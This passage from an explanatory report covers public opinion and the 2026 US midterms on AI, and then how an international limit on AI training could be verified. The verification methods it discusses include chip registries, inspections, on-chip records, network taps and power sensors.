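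Ordinary people's answers may give some indication of how officials would respond. Kertzer compared 162 pairs of experimental results, one from political elites and one from the public in each pair, and found that the two groups responded more alike than political scientists tend to assume. But in other work he warns that officials misjudge what voters want. Seven pairs of surveys between 2004 and 2024, covering 4,852 foreign policy professionals and 13,687 members of the public, showed that the professionals thought the public was more inward-looking than it was. Leaders may therefore reject an agreement because they overestimate how much voters would dislike it.

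The biggest gap is between having an opinion and acting on it. Just before the Senate voted on New START, most Americans supported it, but 83% had heard little or nothing about it. Kreps and colleagues leave voters out of their model for this reason. In 1999 the Senate rejected a ban on all nuclear tests by 51 votes to 48, with only 7% of Republican senators in favour, although polls showed that most Americans wanted it. Senators can safely ignore public opinion when doing so loses them no votes. If the protests of 1963 and 1982 mattered, it was because they made nuclear weapons an issue that could lose a politician an election.

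Experiments in China are harder to interpret, because Xi does not face an election and respondents may hesitate to disagree with their government. Chinese nationalism could still limit what he can concede, but no survey can measure by how much.

### AI in the 2026 midterms

Until 2026 AI had never done an American politician much harm. Democrats won both houses of Congress on 3 November, with at least 259 seats to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), by the law firm Crowell & Moring, quotes an exit poll in which 56% of voters called AI and data centres a "crucial or major factor" in their choice for Congress. CBS News found much the same but noted that other issues mattered more.

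Most of the anger was about data centres. Voters approved 40 of 41 ballot measures restricting them, according to Talking Points Memo's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms*, an article by survey researchers. In August, the researchers had asked 1,000 American adults about reasons for opposing a local data centre. Some 28% mentioned the environment, 15% their quality of life and 10% the cost of electricity and water, while 13% expressed a broad distrust of AI. The Cato Institute's *Three Things the Midterm Election Tells Us About AI* adds that 21 of the successful measures were in Ohio, and that some only required an approval or a zoning change.

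In the August poll, opponents of data centres preferred the Democratic candidate for the House by 48% to 25%, and a link remained after the researchers controlled for party and ideology. This does not prove that data centres changed how people planned to vote, because people who had already turned against Trump may have then turned against the data centres he was promoting.

The AI industry also tested whether money could outweigh public opinion. Leading the Future, a group of political committees that wants light regulation, spent at least $54 million, and Public First, which wants stricter rules, spent more than $63 million. Both get much of their money from people in AI. Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election* reported that OpenAI president Greg Brockman and investor Marc Andreessen support Leading the Future, and that about half of the $80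 million Public First raised came from Anthropic.

The opponents of regulation had a higher win rate. NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* reports that 41 of their 48 candidates won, compared with 10 of Public First's 17. But many of the 48 were running in safe seats. Leading the Future's most prominent success came in June, when Alex Bores, who had written New York's AI law, lost a Democratic primary after it spent $8 million against him. After that, it largely avoided close races. *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (HR NEWS, 2026) describes an analysis by The Intercept, which found that days before the election, only 5% of the two networks' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races.

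Trump's argument that the country must beat China in AI seems to have won few votes. "'Beat China' did not resonate at all in places that it really needed to," the Republican lobbyist Greta Joynes said in *Dems made Big Tech a foil — and they couldn't stop winning* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026). Her remark is only a professional's impression, but it fits the polls in which Americans ranked competition with China below keeping AI under control.

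### What the winners did next

Some politicians changed position even though industry money had helped them. Leading the Future spent over $2 million on advertisements for Byron Donalds, the governor-elect of Florida, who then backed the state AI rules its donors oppose. Ben McAdams, a Utah Democrat and one of its main beneficiaries, called for "federal guardrails". Alex Jacquez, a former adviser to Biden, told NDTV Profit that members of Congress would now fear angry voters more than the industry's spending.

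Democrats are preparing to introduce many AI bills when they take over Congress in January 2027, according to AsiaOne's *Democrats planning flood of AI bills when they take control of Congress* (2026). EconoTimes' *Democrats Prepare AI Bills on Testing, Consumer Safeguards and Liability* (2026) lists independent testing of advanced systems among the plans. Crowell & Moring found support in both parties for several approaches, from compulsory kill switches to a ban on superintelligence. One new member, William Lawrence of Michigan, campaigned mainly against data centres and has called for a pause in AI development.

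Passing such laws will be hard. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, so at least four Republicans would have to join all the Democrats. If Trump vetoed a bill, Congress could override him only with two-thirds of both houses, which would take 11 Republican senators and about 31 Republicans in the House. Trump has resisted anything that might hold the industry back, according to AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026). Democrats also disagree among themselves. Hakeem Jeffries, who is due to become speaker, has not ruled out a special panel on AI, but some incoming committee leaders are lobbying against it to protect their own powers.

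None of these bills would limit China, and we can't infer from any candidate's victory whether voters would accept an agreement that did. The most urgent demand in Congress since the election would move the United States towards confrontation with China. Lau and colleagues report that members of both parties have pushed for stricter controls on chip exports to the country.

Legislators can answer public distrust in this way with little political risk. A voter who doubts that Trump and the technology companies will handle AI responsibly may want domestic laws to restrain them, and may expect Trump to get a bad deal from Xi for the same reason. Republicans made that argument against Obama in 2010, when Senator Jeff Sessions said that a president who wanted a world without nuclear weapons could not be an effective negotiator. Carter faced a different kind of distrust in 1979, when the invasion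 of Afghanistan convinced senators that the Soviets would not keep their word.

Campaigners for the freeze had an answer to both doubts because they asked for a mutual, verifiable halt and put the demand in a sentence that people could vote on. Opponents of data centres have shown that the issue of AI can now decide how some Americans vote, but they have not asked for anything from China.

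## Whether limits on AI could be checked

A freeze on AI would work only if the United States and China could each check that the other was complying, and David Sacks, Trump's adviser, says they could not. Political scientists have studied the history of other weapons to see whether such checks are possible, and engineers have looked at the chips that AI runs on.

### Why some weapons are harder to limit

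In *Dual Use Deception*, Vaynman and Volpe (2023) compared 24 military technologies to find out why states have limited some but not others. They argue that it depends on how easily an outsider can tell the military version of a technology from the civilian one, and how widely the armed forces and the economy use it. Dual use alone explains little, because almost all technology has both civilian and military uses.

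Inspectors have to look more closely to catch cheating when the military and civilian versions of a technology look alike. Limits are hardest to check if the technology is also widely used, because a closer look then exposes secrets that have nothing to do with the agreement.

| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
| **Easy to tell from civilian versions** | Long-range missiles since about 1970: few obstacles to limits | Warships: limits possible, with checks from a distance |
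| **Hard to tell from civilian versions** | Nuclear material: limits possible, with intrusive inspection | Modern biology, cyber weapons, drones: limits fail, or nobody can check them |

Technologies can move between these groups. When the superpowers discussed a missile freeze in 1964, the Soviet Union was launching its spacecraft and its missiles with the same rockets and from the same sites. The United States asked to inspect both, and the Soviet Union refused. By the early 1970s the missiles were in silos, while space rockets had grown larger and still stood on open launch pads, so American analysts could tell them apart in photographs. In biology, military and civilian work became harder to tell apart. Germ weapons were a narrow military speciality when governments banned their use in 1925, but from the 1950s the methods behind them spread through medicine and industry.

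Vaynman and Volpe expect AI to fall into the worst group, which they call the "dead zone", and think efforts to control it will face insurmountable obstacles. Any sign that an AI system was military would lie deep in its code. A government that opened the code to inspectors might also reveal the workings of many of its other weapons and commercial products.

The prediction goes beyond the study's evidence. Only five of the 24 technologies studied fell into the dead zone, and AI was not among the 24 because the study left out technologies that merely support weapons. The prediction also concerns agreements that treat military and civilian AI differently. A cap on the size of all training runs would not require inspectors to tell the two apart, just as the Acheson-Lilienthal plan would have made any national enrichment plant a violation, whatever its purpose. Checking compliance with such a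 cap could still expose secrets.

### What inspectors could count

A company trains a frontier model by running thousands of chips or more together for months to gradually adjust the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine how it responds. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) propose checking agreements by accounting for all large-scale use of such chips. Their working paper, from the American research organisation RAND, draws on 18 interviews with experts. They chose chips over other inputs to training because electricity has too many other uses, and algorithms and data take up too little space to find.

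According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026), fewer than two dozen factories worldwide could make advanced chips in 2023, and only three companies, in Taiwan, South Korea and the United States, made the most advanced ones. Large data centres are also hard to hide completely, because they use a lot of power and give off heat that infrared cameras can detect.

A finished model, by contrast, is a file. The largest take up terabytes, which makes them somewhat awkward to steal, but anyone with a copy can make more. Adapting an existing model for a new purpose usually takes less than 1% of the computing used to train it. A better algorithm may need no new equipment. Baker and colleagues leave small-scale computing out of their scheme, partly to avoid intruding on ordinary computer owners, and they admit that a frontier model could be dangerous even if only a few people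 ran it.

Their scheme has to establish four things about a country:

- It used its declared chips for the work it described.
- That work obeyed the rules.
- The declared chips did no other large job.
- No large group of undeclared chips exists.

A government that wanted to cheat would do so where the checks were weakest, so the whole scheme is only about as reliable as its weakest check.

### Finding the chips

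*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) recommends tracking chips from the factory rather than searching for secret data centres. Scher fears superintelligence, which gives him a reason to hope that limits can work, but the survey acknowledges that much remains to be built.

A chip registry would give every advanced chip an identity and record where it went until it was destroyed. This would reveal if chips disappeared on the way to a customer. Ansari thinks a registry needs engineering but no new science. Finding the chips that companies have already sold is harder, since one estimate puts Nvidia's deliveries to data centres in 2023 alone at nearly 4 million. A registry would also show a rival how much computing power a country had and where it was, which could help the rival choose targets for an attack. Baker and colleagues think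 governments could accept this, as American and Soviet leaders did when they told each other where their nuclear bases were.

Inspectors could also visit data centres, count the chips and install cameras to make sure nobody removed any. This could begin at once if governments allowed it. The inspectors would learn the size and layout of the building, but they would not need to see any code and would not learn what the chips were computing.

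Inspectors would not have to check every chip. If a country had secretly moved 1% of its registered chips elsewhere, and inspectors asked to see 300 chosen at random, the chance that at least one would be missing is 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95%. New START inspectors sampled missiles in the same way, though much more slowly. But sampling can't find a chip that was never registered, such as one from a secret factory.

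A chip's location could also be checked remotely. A server sends the chip a coded question and times the reply. No signal travels faster than light, so a quick reply shows that the chip is nearby. Ansari cites an estimate that a few dozen servers worldwide would be enough and would cost less than $1 million over several years. The method gives only a chip's approximate location. Its weak point is the secret key the chip uses to sign its replies, because anyone who extracted the key could have another machine answer from the expected place.

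### Checking what the chips do

Some proposals rely on the chips themselves. Many modern chips have secure boot, a feature meant to let them run only approved system software. That software could make the chip sign a record of every job, so that a company could not hide a training run or misreport its size. A related feature, Confidential Computing, could let a rival test a model and see only the result. The UK's AI Security Institute has piloted this kind of testing with Anthropic and the non-profit OpenMined.

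On-chip records would give a fuller picture than any other method, but they are far from ready for use between hostile states. In 2020 a graduate student with a laptop broke a security module made by Intel. Engineers usually can't repair hardware flaws once a chip has left the factory. Baker and colleagues calculate that replacing 4 million chips at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. China and the United States would also each have to trust chips designed by the other's companies.

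Separate devices attached to the chips would avoid some of these problems. A network tap copies a random sample of the data passing between chips, and a computer then compares the sample with the work the company has declared. The tap could reveal false declarations and large hidden jobs. It would also handle some of the company's most valuable secrets, so the company would want to keep it off the internet and control everything that left the building. Each side would have to examine the design and take some of the devices apart to make sure they contained no tools for spying or sabotage. Nobody has yet shown that taps can reliably detect false declarations or hidden jobs when a government is trying to evade them.

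Sensors that measure power or temperature expose much less. They could show that chips were busy when their owner claimed they were idle, or were working harder than the declared job required. Data centres already meter their electricity, so a rough form of this monitoring could start now. But Ansari points out that power use alone can't distinguish AI training from other work, such as a climate simulation. Software that also analyses network traffic and other signals has recognised AI training with 95% accuracy, though only when nobody was trying to disguise it.

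Inspectors could check whether a company did the training it declared by repeating small parts of it. The company would save copies of the model at intervals during training. The inspectors would choose one copy at random, run the next stretch of training again and see whether the result roughly matched the next copy. This would happen in a data centre that both sides trusted. The inspecting country would supply and guard the computers, while the inspected country would check what left the building and let out little more than the result. Russian crews similarly covered their warheads but let Americans count them. A clever cheat might be able to fake a series of copies, so the method needs further tests, which researchers are still working on.

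Scher and Thiergart also propose making forbidden training physically difficult. Engineers could connect chips in groups of, for example, 128, with fast links inside each group and very slow ones between groups. The slow links could carry the text of a chatbot's answers but not the huge amounts of data that chips exchange during training. Inspectors would only need to check the cables and equipment, not the code. As with missiles after 1970, the permitted use would look different from the forbidden use. But this design would also restrict what companies could do with expensive equipment, and new training methods that need less communication between chips could get around it.

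### Insiders and spies

The methods that need no new technology depend on people. A treaty could protect and reward employees who report violations, and let inspectors interview engineers separately to see whether their accounts match. Baker and colleagues consider whistleblower programmes the most ready of their six layers of checks. The other five are interviews, national intelligence, on-chip records, network taps and sensors. Insiders can reveal things no sensor would detect, such as a plan to build a secret site. They also know trade secrets, so a treaty would have to limit what they could disclose and to whom.

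How likely insiders are to expose a secret AI project depends on how many people it needs and how loyal they are. Defectors exposed the Soviet biological weapons programme, but only some 14 years after the ban on such weapons took effect.

Intelligence agencies would look for hidden sites with or without permission. A government cannot easily use their findings in public, because showing the evidence may reveal its source. The United States faced this difficulty in its dispute with Russia over the INF Treaty.

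Baker and colleagues describe their six layers as largely independent. If the layers were fully independent and each had a 30% chance of exposing a violation, together they would have an 88% chance. But some layers would probably fail together. A government that built a secret data centre with unregistered chips would escape the on-chip records, taps and sensors. Only insiders and spies would be likely to expose it.

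### A limit from declaration to suspected breach

Suppose the United States and China agree that nobody may use more than 10²⁷ calculations to train a model, a hundred times the EU's threshold for systemic risk. Suppose also that each country has 10 million AI chips, and that each chip can do 400 trillion useful calculations a second, a realistic figure for a leading chip of 2023. How long it would take to break the limit depends on how many chips a cheat could use in secret.

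| Chips in secret use | Time to exceed the limit |
|---|---|
| 10,000 | About 8 years |
| 100,000 | 289 days |
| 500,000 | 58 days |
| 1,000,000 | 29 days |

The agreement starts with declarations. A Chinese company reports a data centre with 200,000 chips and a plan to train a model with 8 × 10²⁶ calculations. The training is within the limit and should take 116 days. American inspectors count a sample of the chips and install power sensors. They repeat random parts of the training in the jointly guarded data centre, and the results match.

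But the sensors show that the chips ran at full speed for 150 days. In the extra 34 days, they could have done another 2.4 × 10²⁶ calculations. If all of these went into the same model, the total would be just over the limit. The company says it was using the chips to answer customers' questions.

This finding is ambiguous, and Baker and colleagues suggest increasingly forceful responses. The Americans could first ask for records of the customers' requests and rerun a sample to see whether the model gives the same answers. If the records were incomplete, they could ask to interview staff or to monitor that one site more closely. They could then demand that the data centre stop work until the matter was settled, or impose a partial penalty.

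They would also have to decide whom to blame. China could normally detect a violation on its own territory before foreign inspectors did, so if it had reported the violation itself, the company would be more likely to be responsible. If China had not reported it, that would suggest the government knew. The inspectors' role would end there, and the outcome would depend on what other governments were willing to do, as it did in North Korea.

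Across a whole country, small inspection errors could hide a violation. If inspectors could account for only 95% of the work done by 10 million chips, the missing 5% would equal the work of 500,000 chips, enough to break the limit in 58 days. With a 1% error, breaking it would take most of a year. Ansari found no published study of how often power readings would wrongly suggest AI training, so nobody can yet say which of these margins is realistic.

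### How long the missing technology would take

Ansari rated the readiness of 20 methods for monitoring, checking or enforcing limits on AI hardware, and matched them with the kinds of rules they could support. Much of what national regulators need is already usable, such as cloud companies' billing records and checks on customers' identities. The methods that would give a treaty the strongest assurance, including on-chip counters and mathematical proof of how a company trained a model, still need years of research.

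Building such features into chips could take 18 months to four years, and getting enough of the new chips into use could take another four. Ansari worries that this is too slow. The plan depends on a few companies making nearly all advanced chips, because governments can require them to include the features. He estimates that this advantage could fade between about 2032 and 2036, as China builds its own industry and training becomes possible with scattered or weaker equipment.

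The ratings are one researcher's reading of published work, and secret projects may be further ahead. His own table also makes the gap look smaller than his conclusion does, since he rates physical inspection as both ready to use and well suited to a treaty. Scher and Thiergart argue more directly that much of the advanced technology is a way to avoid admitting foreign inspectors, so governments that accepted more inspectors could manage with less of that technology. Whether to wait for better chips or admit more inspectors is as much a political choice as a technical one.

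The features also do not have to be unbreakable. A state with a good laboratory could probably tamper with any single chip, but not with tens of thousands by hand. For states, Ansari therefore recommends the standard that nuclear inspectors use, that tampering should leave traces. A hidden weakness designed into every chip would be a more serious threat.

### How far the nuclear comparison goes

In 2023 Mauricio Baker, who later led the work on the six layers, compared AI with nuclear weapons in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*. He argued that some preparation could reduce the difficulties of verification "to levels that were successfully managed in nuclear arms control" (quoted in Ansari).

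It is reasonable to compare advanced chips to enriched uranium because both are scarce and expensive, few suppliers make them, and inspectors can count them. Both also have peaceful uses. A chip registry would resemble the IAEA's accounts of nuclear material, and limits on the sale of chipmaking machines resemble limits on enrichment equipment.

Some of the preparation has begun since 2023, notably the protected testing that newer chips allow. Other changes have made checking harder. Start-ups have trained models with up to 10 billion parameters on computers spread across continents and linked by the ordinary internet. Those models are small by frontier standards, but they weaken the assumption that training needs one huge building. Developers also now improve a model's answers by giving it more computing time after training, which a limit on training would not cover. Baker and colleagues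 accept in their 2025 report that no limit set at a fixed amount of computing is likely to hold indefinitely.

Uranium is easier to inspect than AI chips or models. It is radioactive, so detectors at a border can find it. Nobody can copy it, whereas a stolen model can be copied to a hundred places by the next day. It also has few uses outside power stations and bombs. Vaynman and Volpe think this last difference is why countries accepted IAEA inspectors, who could learn a great deal about a nuclear programme but very little about tanks or aircraft. West German officials worried in 1967 that the Soviets would use the inspections for industrial espionage, but they also saw that inspections could reassure Moscow that West Germany was not building a bomb. An inspector in an AI data centre, by contrast, could come across secrets from banks, hospitals and the army.

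Private companies also own most AI, while governments built the first nuclear weapons. Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, add that nuclear weapons changed over decades and AI changes much faster, so a text may be out of date by the time negotiators agree on it. The EU's threshold, for example, has stayed at 10²⁵ calculations while the computing used for frontier training has doubled about every six months.

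A deeper difference, according to the same paper, is that no instrument can measure whether an AI system is dangerous. Inspectors under the INF Treaty could tell a banned SS-20 from a permitted SS-25 by measuring neutrons from the warheads, and both sides accepted the results. The lack of such an instrument for AI is a strong objection to a treaty that bans "dangerous AI". It is a weaker objection to a limit on chips or calculations, though such a limit controls danger only indirectly.

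The nuclear comparison is still useful despite these differences. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* reviews 43 works that draw on nuclear history and concludes that the differences can be as informative as the similarities. If researchers find that a nuclear method would fail for AI, they have a reason to design another one.

### The sceptics and the replies to them

The most serious objection to counting calculations is that developers keep finding ways to reach the same ability with fewer of them. Suppose that the computing needed for a given ability halves every year. After four years, 10,000 chips could train in six months a model that would originally have taken them about eight years, while staying far below the limit of 10²⁷ calculations. Even if inspectors found every chip and verified every declaration, the agreement would no longer prevent developers from building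 the models it was meant to prevent.

Developers could also get around a limit on training. Ansari describes how a company could train a powerful model in secret, never release it, and use its answers to train a smaller model within the limit. The secret run would violate the limit, but outsiders would see only the smaller, legal model. The scholar Milton Mueller goes further, arguing that AI computing is "just distributed computing" and that governing it would take an unrealistic degree of control over computers in general.

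Baker and colleagues reply that verification does not have to last forever to be useful. It could cover only the most advanced systems, giving governments time to learn what a new kind of AI can do and prepare defences before everyone has it. If governments needed longer, they could also limit chip production or large experiments with new algorithms. These limits would slow the decline in computing needs, but they would be costly and would restrict much harmless work.

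Governments could instead lower the limit every year, but they would then have to watch ever smaller groups of computers, including those of universities and ordinary businesses. The scheme would lose its main advantage, which is that governments need to watch only a few giant sites. The reply that a treaty would buy time is more convincing, but it means the treaty would provide a delay of a few years, which helps only if somebody uses those years well.

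Other sceptics fear that verification would give too much power to whoever controls it. If chips needed a regularly renewed licence to run, whoever issued the licences could shut down another country's hospitals and banks along with its AI laboratories. For now that power would lie mostly with the United States. China would be very unlikely to accept this, and many American allies might not either. Engineers have suggested licences that need the approval of several governments, but nobody has built such a system. People who distrust their own leaders have a similar reason to worry about a government that could monitor every large computer in the country. Baker and colleagues take this danger seriously and want the monitoring to cover only the largest users and reveal as little as possible.

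American export controls help these plans by keeping advanced chips in fewer countries, which reduces the number of governments that would have to take part in an agreement. But the controls also encourage China to build its own chip factories, whose output no foreign registry would record. Baker and colleagues suggest that the United States sell more chips to countries that let it verify how they use them.

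### Agreements that ask for less

Governments could check some promises without counting every chip. If the United States and China exchanged safety tests, as Scott Bessent has proposed, each would want to know that the other had tested the real model rather than a safer version. Confidential computing could let both sides run an agreed test on a model without revealing its weights, then confirm that the developer had released the same model. Scher and Thiergart expect simple versions of this soon, but warn that today's chips may not withstand an attack by a powerful state and that the tests are still crude.

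The understanding on military AI that Bessent announced after Shenzhen would be much harder to check. A system that selects targets may need only a few chips, so the methods for finding large training runs would not reveal it. Even an inspector who found the system could not tell from the hardware whether an officer had considered each strike or approved whatever appeared on the screen.

For technologies like this, Vaynman and Volpe suggest that states agree on behaviour and watch for its effects, instead of limiting what each side may own. Fujimoto and Benz think it may be too early for full arms control on AI, and point to the confidence-building measures of the Cold War, which reduced risks through openness and cooperation without limiting weapons. But when states monitor only behaviour, they learn of a violation only after the harm. Governments might accept that risk for a break-in at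 a website, but probably not for a system that could give one side a decisive advantage the first time it was used.
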